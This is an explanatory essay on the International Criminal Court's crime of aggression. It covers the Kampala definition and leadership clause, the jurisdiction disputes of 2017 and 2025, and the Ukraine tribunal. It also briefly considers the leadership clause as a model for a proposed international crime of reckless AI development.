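# The Crime of Aggression and Its Leadership Clause as a Model for an International AI Risk Crime

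## The crime of aggression and the court that can try it

The crime of aggression is the offence of leading a state into a grave and plainly unlawful use of armed force against another state. It is one of four crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague, can try, and the only one restricted to a state's leaders. The Court's member states agreed on its definition in 2010 at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, and the Court has had the power to try it since 17 July 2018. Because it applies only to leaders, it is an obvious model for punishing decisions made by a few people at the top of a large organisation, which may include decisions to build or release a dangerous AI system.

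### Whom the Court tries

States created the ICC through a treaty, the Rome Statute. A diplomatic conference in Rome adopted it on 17 July 1998, and it came into force on 1 July 2002. In November 2026 the Court had 125 state parties, meaning states that have joined, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026), but that number includes seven that have formally begun the year-long process of leaving. Four of the seven began after July 2026, when the United States, which has never joined, launched a campaign to "dismantle the court". On 9 October the US government imposed full sanctions on the Court itself. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, describes the Court as being in "survival mode". None of this has changed the Court's legal powers, but it affects how much anyone should expect from them.

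Article 25 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (ICC, 2021) gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it cannot try states or corporations. The same article leaves intact the separate rules of international law under which a state may still be responsible for its conduct. Under Article 27, a head of state or a minister is as liable as anyone else, and any immunity attached to the office does not prevent the Court from trying them. This rule is essential for aggression, because immunity for presidents and ministers would leave almost nobody to charge.

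The ICC's public guide, *The crimes*, explains that the Court takes a case only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. It has no police and relies on governments to make arrests, and a trial cannot start without the accused. Some governments do not cooperate. Tajikistan, for example, did not arrest the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, when he visited in 2025, although the Court wants him for alleged war crimes in Ukraine. Judges can sentence a convicted person to up to 30 years in prison or, in exceptional cases, to life.

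### Four crimes, and what aggression adds

Genocide means killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming the group in certain other ways, with intent to destroy it in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture, enslavement and deportation when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the rules for fighting a war, such as killing prisoners, bombing hospitals or using child soldiers. Anyone from a private soldier to a general can commit any of these crimes.

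Aggression concerns the decision to use force in the first place. The gap it fills is easy to miss. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle, within the rules of war, commits no war crime, and this is so even if the soldier's own government had no right to start the war. A handbook for governments, the Assembly of States Parties' *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2023), calls this a loophole in the Rome Statute. Without aggression on the list, the treaty would give no protection to the lives of the troops on either side of an illegal war, however many of them died. (Liechtenstein's mission to the United Nations and its partner institutes wrote the handbook to persuade governments to ratify, so it puts the case for the crime warmly. On this point it is right.)

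### Having a definition and having jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a court's power to try a particular person for a crime, and it depends on facts such as where and when the person acted and their citizenship. A massacre can meet the definition of genocide and still fall outside the ICC's jurisdiction. For genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, the Court can normally act only if the alleged crimes took place on or after 1 July 2002, and were committed either on the territory of a state party or by a citizen of one. A state outside the treaty can also accept the Court's jurisdiction for a particular case, and the UN Security Council can refer situations that would otherwise fall outside it, as it did with Darfur and Libya. For aggression, the states parties adopted separate and much narrower jurisdiction rules at Kampala.

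Conduct can also be a crime where the ICC has no jurisdiction. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression was a crime under customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding. The handbook lists about 30 countries, including Russia and Ukraine, that already had an offence of aggression in their criminal codes before Kampala.

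Between 1998 and 2010 the Rome Statute listed the crime of aggression but had neither a definition of it nor rules for the Court's jurisdiction over it. Most delegations at Rome wanted aggression on the list, since the victors of the Second World War had convicted German and Japanese leaders of starting aggressive wars and the judges at Nuremberg had called it the supreme international crime. But they could not agree on a definition. Some governments wanted to cover only full "wars of aggression", while others preferred the wider idea of "acts of aggression", which the UN General Assembly had defined in 1974. Van der Vyver (2011) describes the underlying problem as turning what was essentially an act of a state into the liability of an individual. The Security Council's role was even harder to settle, because some states insisted that the Court should prosecute only after the Council had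 found that one state had committed aggression against another, and others rejected this condition. So the conference put aggression in Article 5 as the fourth crime and added a paragraph that barred the Court from trying anyone for it until the states parties had adopted a definition and jurisdiction rules. Kreß and von Holtzendorff, who write as insiders, explain in *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (2010) that the conference also instructed a preparatory commission to draft both, and that the arrangement ruled out any aggression case for at least seven years. The wait turned out to be twenty years.

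### Article 8 bis, part by part

The definition adopted at Kampala is Article 8 bis. "Bis" is Latin for "twice", and treaty drafters use it to insert a new article after an old one without renumbering the rest. The article's first paragraph is a single dense sentence that is easier to explain with an example. Suppose the president of an invented country, Arvenia, sends forty thousand troops into neighbouring Tolm. They occupy Tolm's main port, and the president declares the surrounding province part of Arvenia.

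There has to be an act by a state. An "act of aggression" is one state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another, or in any other way that is inconsistent with the UN Charter, the treaty that forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The drafters then copied seven examples from the General Assembly's 1974 definition:

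- invasion, and any occupation or annexation that follows from it;
- bombardment;
- a blockade of ports or coasts;
- an attack on another state's armed forces;
- keeping troops in a host country beyond the terms it agreed to;
- lending territory to a state that uses it to attack a third;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to do the fighting.

An act of aggression does not require a declaration of war. Arvenia's invasion is the clearest case on the list. If Tolm had attacked first and Arvenia had only repelled the attack, Arvenia's use of force would have been lawful self-defence and therefore not an act of aggression.

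The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression was guidance for the Security Council, and it dealt with the conduct of states, not the guilt of individuals. Article 8 bis keeps that material and bases the individual's crime on it. Arvenia therefore commits an *act* of aggression, but only a person can commit the *crime* of aggression.

An act of aggression must be, by its "character, gravity and scale", a "manifest violation" of the Charter. If Arvenia had only sent one patrol across the river at night, and it had traded fire with Tolm's border guards for an hour and gone home, that might well have been an unlawful use of force, but a court would be unlikely to find it grave or large enough. Arvenia's invasion involved forty thousand troops and an annexation, so it would meet the test much more easily. The ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010), the resolution that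 adopted the definition, includes the negotiators' agreed "understandings" about the amendments. Under one of them, character, gravity and scale must together justify the word "manifest", and no single component can be enough alone. The first half of that wording seems to require all three, but the second half rules out only relying on one, so a case that is strong on two and weak on the third is open to argument.

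The accused must also have personally taken part in the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of the act of aggression, wording that closely follows the Allies' charter for the Nuremberg trial. Arvenia's chief of staff planned the invasion, and the president initiated it by giving the order. A minister of education who learned of the war from the news did none of these things. The state's act must also have taken place. If the president had called off the invasion on the last night, the general staff's plans would not amount to the crime, however detailed they were.

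The last part of the sentence is the leadership clause. The accused must be someone "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" what a state does in politics or with its armed forces. Without the clause, a prosecutor could at least argue that an Arvenian tank driver who crosses the border executes the invasion in the ordinary sense of the word. The clause defeats that argument because the driver controls only one tank. If the driver goes on to shoot prisoners, that is a war crime, and the leadership clause has no bearing on it. According to a footnote in the Kampala resolution, several people may hold such a position at once, so the president and the chief of staff could both qualify. How far down the ranks the clause reaches, and whether it can cover anyone outside government, depend on the meaning of "control" and "direct".

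The Rome Statute also punishes accomplices, people who help or encourage a crime that someone else commits. If the leadership limit covered only the main offender, the driver could still be convicted as an accomplice. A 2002 draft would have excluded aggression from the accomplice rules altogether. The final text instead adds Article 25(3 bis), which applies those rules to aggression only where the accomplice is also a leader. A defence minister who took no part in the plan but knowingly found the money for it could therefore be guilty as an accomplice, but the driver and the clerk who typed the orders could not. Kreß and von Holtzendorff call aggression an "absolute leadership crime" for this reason, and they report that the negotiators reached a solid consensus on the point early, when much else was still in dispute.

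Under the elements listed in the resolution, the prosecutor must also prove that the accused knew the facts that made the use of force a manifest violation of the Charter. The prosecutor does not have to show that the accused had thought about the law. If the president of Arvenia knew that Tolm had attacked nobody, a memo from government lawyers declaring the invasion legal would be a weak defence. The president would have a stronger defence if he or she had believed a false report that Tolm's army was already over the border.

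If Arvenia never joined the Rome Statute, the Court cannot try the president for aggression unless the Security Council refers the matter, even if every part of the crime is proved. If Tolm is a state party, though, the Court can try the tank driver for the prisoners' deaths.

### Why aggression attracts people who want new crimes

Aggression is the only crime that the states parties have brought into operation since the Court opened. They have also lengthened the list of war crimes, adding biological weapons and blinding lasers in 2017, but the Court could already try war crimes. For anyone proposing a new international offence, aggression is therefore the recent example of governments agreeing on a definition, writing it into the treaty and giving a standing court the power to apply it. It is a limited precedent, because aggression had been listed in Article 5 since 1998 and had led to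 convictions in the 1940s, and a wholly new offence would have neither advantage. The Court had also yet to investigate a single case of aggression by July 2025, and only 49 of the 125 states parties had ratified the amendments, according to a note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

The built-in limit on who can be guilty is probably the stronger attraction, and the part relevant to AI. An AI risk crime would be an international offence of creating a risk of catastrophe by developing or releasing AI. No such offence exists. Its natural targets would be frontier developers, the companies and projects that train the most capable general-purpose models, and many people work for them. Under ordinary accomplice rules, an engineer who kept a training run going or a contractor who wired the data centre might have reason to worry about prosecution. A clause modelled on Article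 25(3 bis) would exclude them but still cover the people who gave the orders. According to the handbook, the leadership clause "will result in a very low number of potential suspects", which is one reason national courts may find foreign leaders hard to prosecute. A drafter who did not want to criminalise a whole profession would see that low number as an advantage. But the clause was written for people who run states, and most frontier developers are companies.

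## How the Kampala amendments were adopted, activated and limited

The definition of aggression, including its leadership clause, was largely settled before delegations met in Kampala from 31 May to 11 June 2010. A working group had reached consensus on it in February 2009, and that consensus held after the United States returned to the talks. Delegations still had to decide whose leaders the Court could try and who could stop it from trying them. They resolved most of this in Kampala, but the part they left unclear nearly caused the project to fail seven years later.

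### The bargain of June 2010

Delegations still disagreed, as they had at Rome, about whether the Security Council should have to find that aggression had occurred before a prosecution could proceed. Such a rule would have given each of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) a veto over every case. Kreß (2018), in *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression*, contrasts a Chinese diplomat's vigorous plea for this rule with India's fierce opposition to any strong role for the Council.

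The other dispute was over whether the Court needed the attacking state's consent to try that state's leaders. Liechtenstein, whose diplomats had pushed the negotiations forward since 2003, described the split in a paper annexed to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017). Roughly half the delegations wanted an opt-in, so that the Court could try a state's leaders only if that state had accepted the amendments. The other half wanted the ordinary rule for genocide and war crimes, under which the Court has jurisdiction if the crime takes place on a member's territory.

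The compromise grew out of proposals by Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland on one side and Canada on the other. The Court would have jurisdiction over leaders of member states unless their state opted out, and states outside the Rome Statute would be exempt. The Security Council would get time to act first, but no veto. Liechtenstein's mission and its partners explain in the Assembly of States Parties handbook that delegations could agree to a Court independent of the Council because the consent rules had already limited the cases it could take.

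Delegates reached agreement only after the organisers had stopped the conference clocks, a diplomatic fiction that let a meeting due to end on 11 June run on into the night. They adopted the package by consensus, which means that no state objected and nobody voted. Its formal name is resolution RC/Res.6. Besides the definition, the elements of the crime and the understandings, it contains two new articles on jurisdiction, 15 bis and 15 ter, and a commitment to review the amendments seven years after the Court began to use its new power. (The review fell due in July 2025, and the attempt to widen the rules failed.)

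### Thirty acceptances and one more decision

An amendment to the Rome Statute's list of crimes normally takes effect for each state one year after that state ratifies or accepts it, two terms with the same legal effect. For aggression, the negotiators added two further conditions that had to be met before the Court could exercise jurisdiction over the crime at all, even for states that had already accepted the amendment.

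Under the first condition, the Court could try only crimes of aggression committed at least a year after thirty states had accepted the amendments. Liechtenstein was the first to accept them, in May 2012, and the State of Palestine was the thirtieth, on 26 June 2016. Some governments do not recognise Palestine as a state, so an accused leader might have disputed the count. The Netherlands and Chile accepted three months later, so the count no longer depended on Palestine, and Kreß remembers some relief that nobody would have to settle the question.

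The states parties also had to take a further decision, after 1 January 2017, by the majority needed to adopt an amendment. Without consensus, this required two thirds of all the states parties, or 82 votes in December 2017. Only 35 had accepted the amendments by then, so the states that most wanted to activate the crime needed the support of states that had not accepted them. The handbook describes this condition as the last piece of the Kampala compromise, and it turned out to give states more bargaining power than any other piece.

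The Court can try aggression only if it was committed on or after 17 July 2018, the date the states parties chose for activating its jurisdiction over the crime. It therefore could not try Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as aggression, even if the Security Council referred the case.

### How a case would start

Suppose that Arvenia and Tolm, the invented neighbours from the previous section, both belong to the Court and have accepted the amendments, and that Arvenia has not opted out. Article 15 bis governs any case that the Security Council has not referred to the Court. Under it, Tolm or any other member state can refer the invasion to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor can take it up on their own initiative (*proprio motu*).

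Once the prosecutor concludes that there is a reasonable basis to investigate aggression, he or she must check whether the Council has determined that Arvenia committed an act of aggression, and notify the UN Secretary-General. If the Council has made that finding, the investigation can go ahead. If it has not done so within six months of the notification, the prosecutor can proceed only with the authorisation of the Pre-Trial Division. The Division consists of all the judges assigned to the early stages of cases, whereas a panel of three normally decides for other crimes. When a state refers a suspected genocide, the prosecutor can start investigating without a judge's approval, but a state's referral for aggression still needs the Division's authorisation if the Council has made no finding.

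The Council can still suspend an investigation for a year at a time under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which applies to all four crimes, but the resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Under the monopoly that some states wanted, a single veto by one of Arvenia's allies would have ended the case, whereas Article 15 bis lets the prosecutor apply to the judges after six months if the Council is deadlocked.

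The wait applies only to aggression. If Arvenian soldiers shot prisoners, the prosecutor could start investigating those war crimes while the Council was still considering the invasion. A Council finding against Arvenia would not settle the trial, because the judges have to reach their own conclusion, and Arvenia's president could still argue self-defence.

### Outsiders, opt-outs and the Security Council's route

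The procedure applies only if both states belong to the Court, because Article 15 bis(5) bars the Court from trying aggression committed by nationals of a state outside the Rome Statute or on such a state's territory. Arvenia's president would therefore be safe from prosecution if either Arvenia or Tolm were a non-member. The exclusion also denies non-members the Court's protection when they are attacked.

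ECCHR (2025), a legal organisation based in Berlin, points out that the special declaration by which a non-member can accept the Court's jurisdiction over other crimes is no help here: the exclusion holds even when the victim has made one. The exclusion is also the reason why the Court cannot try Russia's leaders for aggression against Ukraine, and why other states set up a separate tribunal to do so. (A treaty on AI with a similar clause would leave out the developers of every state that stayed away.)

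A member state can obtain nearly the same immunity for its leaders by opting out under Article 15 bis(4). To do this, it must lodge a declaration with the Registrar, the Court's chief administrator, before the act of aggression takes place. The state can withdraw the declaration at any time and is supposed to reconsider it within three years, but the declaration remains in force even if the state never reconsiders it.

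An opt-out covers only aggression that the state itself commits, so a state that has accepted the amendments can opt out and still have the Court's protection if another state attacks it. This may be a bad deal for other states, but the negotiators accepted it to bring cautious governments in.

None of these limits applies when the Security Council refers a situation to the Court under Article 15 ter. The Court can then try aggression whether or not the states involved have joined the Rome Statute, accepted the amendments or opted out, and the prosecutor does not have to wait six months. But the Council must agree to the referral, and any permanent member can veto one that threatens its own leaders or those of its allies.

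### The dispute over Article 121(5)

Most members have neither accepted the amendments nor opted out, and the rules described so far don't cover them. Suppose Arvenia joined the Rome Statute in 2002 and has ignored the amendments, while Tolm has accepted them. Can the Court try Arvenia's president for aggression against Tolm?

Article 121(5) is the Rome Statute's general rule for amending its list of crimes. For each state that accepts an amendment, it takes effect one year later. If a state does not accept it, the Court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" over the new crime when that state's nationals commit it or when it happens on that state's territory. Everyone agreed that the one-year delay applied to aggression, but they disagreed about the exemption for non-accepting states.

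Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom set out the narrow reading in a joint paper of March 2017. In their view the exemption covers aggression as it would any other amendment, so Arvenia's president could not be prosecuted. They pointed out that under RC/Res.6 the amendments "shall enter into force in accordance with article 121, paragraph 5", and that nothing in the resolution suggests that only half of that paragraph applies. They also relied on the general law of treaties, under which an amendment does not bind a party that has not agreed to it. They argued that if thirty acceptances and one decision could expose the leaders of every member to prosecution, the states at Kampala would have created an amendment procedure that the Rome Statute does not contain.

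Other delegations on the same side added that no state could have consented in 1998 to prosecutions for a crime that had no definition yet. On the opposite view, they said, a country's leaders could face trial in The Hague even though its parliament had never approved the amendments or passed a law letting its own courts deal with the case first.

Liechtenstein answered in April 2017, and Argentina, Botswana, Samoa, Slovenia and Switzerland in August. On their wide reading, the Court can try Arvenia's president because the crime happened on the territory of a state that had accepted the amendments and Arvenia had not opted out. They thought the other side had confused whether a treaty binds a state with whether a court may try that state's citizens. The amendments do not bind Arvenia. But if an Arvenian robs a bank in Tolm, Tolm's courts can try the robber without Arvenia's permission, and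 the ICC can likewise try citizens of a non-member for war crimes committed on a member's territory. The five states remarked that the governments now objecting had apparently never objected to that.

They argued that more specific rules displace the exemption. Every state that joins the Rome Statute accepts the Court's jurisdiction over the crimes listed in Article 5, and aggression has been on that list from the start. Article 5(2) also required the states parties to set the conditions for trying it, and they chose an opt-out.

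I think most readers would agree that the opt-out is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. An opt-out normally makes sense only if states are covered by default. RC/Res.6 also lets a state opt out *before* it accepts the amendments, when, on the narrow reading, it would have nothing to opt out of. The drafting history also counts against the narrow reading. Until almost the end of the Kampala conference, the text contained two draft understandings, one applying the exemption to aggression and the other disapplying it. Delegates deleted both when the opt-out was added because, according to Liechtenstein, it had answered the question.

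Supporters of the narrow reading replied that a state might accept the amendments to gain protection as a victim and then opt out to shield its own leaders, so the opt-out would have a use even if no state were subject to jurisdiction by default. Liechtenstein objected that this would let an aggressor "shield its leaders from jurisdiction not just once, but twice", and that no delegation at Kampala had asked for such a system. The objection is fair, but the reply does show that the narrow reading is coherent. That reading is harder to reconcile with the provision on opting out before acceptance. Supporters of the narrow reading said only that the provision could not make an unaccepted amendment binding, which is true but does not explain the provision's purpose.

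The narrow reading is easier to defend on the wording of Article 121(5) alone, but the evidence of what delegations thought they were agreeing to in 2010 mostly favours the wide reading. However, Japan had defended the narrow reading throughout, and several delegations said in 2017 that they had left Kampala believing the amendments would not apply to states that did not accept them. Canada's position is harder to explain because it had helped to build the opt-out compromise. Kreß calls its later support for the narrow reading "more than a little astonishing".

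### New York, December 2017

The member states spent 2017 trying to resolve this before the session of their Assembly that was due to decide on activation. Nadia Kalb, an Austrian diplomat, chaired seven meetings. In October, France and the United Kingdom presented a paragraph that spelled out the narrow reading and said they would join a consensus only if the decision contained it. Palestine responded with a paragraph quoting the opt-out rule. Switzerland proposed activating the jurisdiction and leaving the legal question to the judges, and more than 30 delegations supported this.

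Supporters of the narrow reading did not want to risk the judges disagreeing with them. So when the Assembly met in New York on 4 December, delegates looked for an arrangement that would give worried governments certainty and let both sides keep their legal views. Kreß drafted one with Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor who had taken the opposite side. A state would write to the Registrar to say that it held the narrow reading, and the Court would treat the letter as an opt-out if it ever adopted the wide one. Brazil, Portugal and New Zealand instead suggested a list that any state could ask to join. The Court would not exercise jurisdiction over aggression committed by a listed state's nationals or on its territory. New Zealand believed that the narrow reading was correct.

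Either device would have protected French and British leaders, but France and the United Kingdom refused both and insisted that all the states parties endorse the narrow reading. Kreß writes that he does not find it easy to understand why, and he suspects that his own draft would have given them more legal certainty than they got. He took part in the negotiations and was attached to that draft, but the aftermath lends his suspicion some support.

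The other states could have called a vote, but they were not sure of winning. Many also thought it unwise to activate jurisdiction over a crime of this political weight by outvoting the only two permanent members of the Security Council that belong to the Court. They could also have gone home without activation and hoped for another chance. Late on the last night, with the clocks stopped again, the Assembly's two vice-presidents proposed a text that gave France and Britain what they had asked for. The Assembly of States Parties adopted it as resolution ICC-ASP/16/Res.5, *Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (2017).

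The resolution's first operative paragraph activates the jurisdiction from 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after the Rome Statute was adopted. In paragraph 2 the Assembly "confirms" that, when a state or the prosecutor starts a case, the Court shall not exercise jurisdiction over aggression committed by a national or on the territory of a state party that has not accepted the amendments. Paragraph 3, a concession to the states that had opposed this limit, reaffirms two provisions of the Rome Statute: Article 40(1), on the independence of the judges, and Article 119(1), under which the Court itself settles disputes about its judicial functions.

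France then asked to move paragraph 3 into the preamble, where it would have carried less weight. Switzerland objected. For a while it looked possible that a century of effort to create an international court with power over aggression would fail over where to put one sentence. Delegates from South Africa, Samoa and Portugal appealed for agreement, a vice-president asked a last time whether delegates could accept the text as it stood, and France and Britain let it pass. It was about 12:40 a.m. on 15 December, although the resolution is dated 14 December. *ASP Plenary Meetings* (2018), the Public International Law and Policy Group's notes on the meeting, records that no state that spoke was genuinely happy with the text.

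The same observers thought paragraph 2 settled the argument. They concluded that the Court has jurisdiction only over members that have accepted the amendments, and that the others need do nothing to stay out. They are probably right about how the Court will behave, but the law is less clear. The Assembly cannot amend the Rome Statute by "confirming" what it means, since an amendment has its own procedure and needs governments to accept it afterwards. The resolution may still guide the judges, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a court to take account of later agreements between the parties about how to interpret their treaty.

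Many of the states that gave way that night put their disagreement on record. Liechtenstein declared its "firm view" that the Court "must and will apply the law contained in the Kampala amendments". Paragraph 3 leaves the judges free to agree with Liechtenstein. Kreß regards that paragraph as a symbolic concession that only states the obvious, but it does confirm that the Assembly does not decide cases.

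The meaning of Article 15 bis(4) was still contested in August 2026. According to crimeofaggression.info's *Why ICC States Parties Should Ratify the Crime of Aggression Amendments* (2026), most of the states and experts who have expressed an opinion favour the wide reading. The group behind the site campaigns for more acceptances, and its case is easier to make if every acceptance protects a country against more potential aggressors. Its count may well be accurate, but a prosecutor would still be taking a large risk by resting the Court's first aggression case on the wide reading, against the text of a consensus resolution.

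### Which pairs of states the Court can reach

The table covers cases that the Security Council did not refer. "Yes" means that the Court has jurisdiction under both readings. Liechtenstein drew up a smaller chart for the 2017 talks that covered only states parties and only the wide reading.

| Aggressor | Victim has accepted | Victim is a party but has not accepted | Victim has accepted and opted out | Victim is not a party |
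|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has accepted | Yes | Wide reading only | Yes | No |
| Is a party but has not accepted | Wide reading only | No | Wide reading only | No |
| Has opted out | No | No | No | No |
| Is not a party | No | No | No | No |

A state can also opt out without ever accepting the amendments, as Kenya did in 2015. Such a state belongs in the third row when it is the aggressor. Opting out does not change the protection a state already has, so as a victim it belongs with the parties that have not accepted.

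Of the sixteen combinations, the Court has jurisdiction in two on the narrow reading and five on the wide one. The practical effect depends on how many states fall into each group. The UN Secretary-General keeps the official record of acceptances. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendements au Statut de Rome de la Cour pénale internationale* still lists 49, and the Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements* gives the same figure. The newest is from Seychelles, which deposited its acceptance on 1 July 2025. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments on the Crime of Aggression to the Rome Statute* records that it took effect on 1 July 2026 under the one-year rule, so all 49 are now in force. Opt-outs do not appear on the UN's list because states lodge them with the Court's Registrar. Kenya's was the only one that delegations mentioned in the 2017 talks.

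Leaving opt-outs aside, the 125 members of the Rome Statute form 15,500 possible pairs of attacker and victim. On the narrow reading, both states must be among the 49 that have ratified the amendments, which covers 2,352 pairs, or about 15 per cent. On the wide reading, one is enough, which covers 9,800 pairs, or about 63 per cent. Neither reading covers attacks by or on a state outside the Statute, so both exclude any attack by China, Russia or the United States.

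France and the United Kingdom belong to the Court but have not accepted the amendments. On the wide reading, their leaders could be prosecuted for using force against one of the 49 states that have, unless their governments opted out. On the narrow reading, the Court cannot prosecute the leaders of any permanent member of the Security Council without a referral from the Council, which any of the five can veto. That helps explain why the two governments fought so hard over one paragraph, though each could have had the same protection by filing an opt-out declaration with the Registrar.

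The 49 states that have accepted the amendments include Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Argentina and Ukraine. Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and South Africa are not among them, even though Brazil and South Africa worked hard for activation. A state's view of Article 121(5) does not predict acceptance very well. Poland and Denmark both took the narrow view in 2017, but Poland had accepted the amendments in 2014, and Denmark has also accepted them, though its acceptance does not cover Greenland or the Faroe Islands.

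The number could soon fall. Niger, one of the 49, gave notice in June 2026 that it was leaving the Rome Statute, as did Mali and Burkina Faso, which had never accepted the amendments. All three stay bound for a year after their notices, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *International Justice Campaign Update* (2026). When the year is up, Niger will move from the first row of the table to the last. The Court will have no jurisdiction over its leaders for any later act of aggression, or over the leaders of any state that attacks it.

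## Attempts to close the jurisdiction gap since 2018

In the first seven years after its jurisdiction over aggression was activated, the ICC did not investigate anyone for the crime. The ICC Assembly of States Parties recorded this in *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), the resolution that ended its special session on the subject that July. Wars during those years included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which the UN General Assembly condemned within a week as aggression on a scale that Europe had not seen for decades.

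Ukraine ratified the Rome Statute in October 2024, became a member on 1 January 2025 and accepted the Kampala amendments, which is all that a victim state can do under the treaty. But Russia is not a member, so Article 15 bis(5) bars the Court from prosecuting its leaders for aggression, and Russia can veto any referral by the Security Council. The same bar protects the leaders of Belarus, which is also not a member and let Russian troops invade from its territory.

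The Court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin on a charge of unlawfully deporting children from occupied areas of Ukraine, a war crime. The ordinary territorial rule for war crimes gives the Court jurisdiction over that charge, but it cannot try him for starting the war.

### The proposal to treat aggression like the other crimes

In November 2024 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu circulated a paper on what the coming review of the Kampala amendments should achieve. On 4 April 2025 they sent the UN Secretary-General a formal amendment. A "Group of Friends" of 37 states, including the five, backed them. Poland and Denmark belonged to the group, although both had defended the narrow reading in 2017.

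The five states' amendment would replace two paragraphs of Article 15 bis, one containing the opt-out and the other excluding non-members, with the rule that ordinarily applies to genocide and war crimes. The Court would have jurisdiction if either the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused's nationality had accepted the aggression amendments. A state that had not accepted them, even one outside the Rome Statute, could accept the Court's jurisdiction by lodging a declaration with the Registrar.

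Under the new rule, Tolm's acceptance would be enough for the Court to try the president of its invented neighbour, Arvenia, whether Arvenia had ignored the amendments, opted out or never joined the Court. Among the Court's members, the rule would cover the same 63 per cent of possible pairs as the wide reading, and states could not reduce that figure by opting out. It would also cover an attack by China, Russia or the United States on any of the 49 states that have accepted the amendments.

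The five states' proposal, which supporters called "harmonisation", would still treat aggression somewhat differently from the other crimes. It would leave the definition and the leadership clause unchanged, and keep the six-month wait for the Security Council and the requirement that the Pre-Trial Division authorise an investigation.

### Why some states resisted

A working group of the ICC Assembly of States Parties met six times between January and July 2025 to prepare for the session. The Assembly's *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) does not name the governments that made most of the arguments in it. The open resistance came from Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which submitted a joint paper in June and a rival draft resolution on 27 June, ten days before the session opened.

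The five wanted the session to begin with the existing Kampala amendments and discuss why so few states had ratified them, what difficulties governments had met in doing so, and how national courts and the ICC should share the work. Some delegations added that considering a new text before every member had spoken would prejudge the review. This objection is weak because states had known since 2010 that a review was coming and had received the proposal eight months earlier.

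The argument about consent was more serious. Some governments said the opt-out was part of a hard-won compromise, and warned that automatically applying new rules to states that had not ratified the amendments might infringe their sovereignty. Supporters of the new rules replied that the opt-out permitted selective justice, and that the Court had always been able to try nationals of non-members for the other three crimes.

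Delegations also disagreed about how the amendment could lawfully take effect. Article 121(5), which had divided them in 2017, covers changes to the definitions of the crimes. Most other amendments fall under Article 121(4) and bind every member once seven-eighths of members have accepted them. Supporters argued that Article 121(4) applied because they were changing only the Court's jurisdiction, not the definition. The working group's report puts the seven-eighths threshold at 109 states, though seven-eighths of 125 members rounds up to 110. The Kampala amendments had received 49 acceptances in fifteen years.

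If enough states did accept the amendment, the new jurisdiction rules would bind members that had never accepted the definition of aggression. One view in the working group was that this would make it "virtually impossible for the Court to proceed". Liechtenstein tried to avoid this problem with a draft resolution under which the amendment would take effect only for states that accepted it, a year after each did so. States that had already accepted the Kampala amendments would stay under the old rules until it took effect for them.

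That solution added a third group of states to the existing two, and some delegations feared that a reform meant to unify the rules would fragment them further. Its legal basis was also uncertain. Supporters argued that the Assembly could design its own procedure, as the Kampala conference had largely done. Others argued that such a decision would carry weight in interpreting the treaty only if the Assembly adopted it by consensus. If they were right, any state could weaken the reform by refusing to join the consensus.

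Under the rival draft, the Assembly would have called a conference on the proposal only after a set share of members had ratified the Kampala amendments, with "two-thirds" in brackets as the suggested figure. Two-thirds of the 125 members is 84, 35 more than had ratified. Fewer than four states a year had been ratifying, so the conference would probably have had to wait until the mid-2030s. At least four of the draft's five sponsors had not ratified the amendments and could have shortened the wait by doing so.

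### What the session decided

The special session met in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025 and adopted neither draft. The members instead adopted resolution ICC-ASP/S-1/Res.1 by consensus, committing themselves to "the aim of strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression". They will hold another special session of up to five days in New York in 2029 to consider the five states' amendment. Before then, they will meet for up to two days in 2027 to take stock, and a dedicated subgroup must report to the Assembly every year.

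The resolution also records that many members see a gap in the Court's jurisdiction, while others regard the current rules as a balance "agreed at Kampala and confirmed in 2017". The 2017 confirmation refers to the activation resolution, which opponents of reform could now cite as part of a settled bargain.

The resolution annexes the supporters' text, sets a date for considering it, and no longer includes the two-thirds condition. But in 2029 states will have to consider the text alongside "other possible routes", which could mean only a campaign for more ratifications. Without consensus, adoption will require about 84 votes, and the Group of Friends had 37 members. Under Liechtenstein's one-year rule, an amendment adopted in 2029 could not take effect for any state before 2030.

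### A tribunal that relies on Ukraine's own jurisdiction

On 25 June 2025, twelve days before the special session opened, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Alain Berset, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, signed an agreement to create a separate court, the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is not part of the European Union, expelled Russia in March 2022. Ukraine's parliament ratified the agreement on 15 July 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Committee of Ministers of Council of Europe approves agreement*.

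The agreement and the Tribunal's Statute, which the Council of Europe has published together, avoid the Kampala rules by not using the ICC's jurisdiction. Article 1 of the Statute bases the Tribunal's power on "the territorial jurisdiction of Ukraine". Any state can try people for crimes committed on its territory, whatever their nationality, and aggression is an offence under Article 437 of Ukraine's criminal code. Ukraine is in effect lending the Tribunal its own power to prosecute. Russia's consent is therefore unnecessary, and the Security Council has no role.

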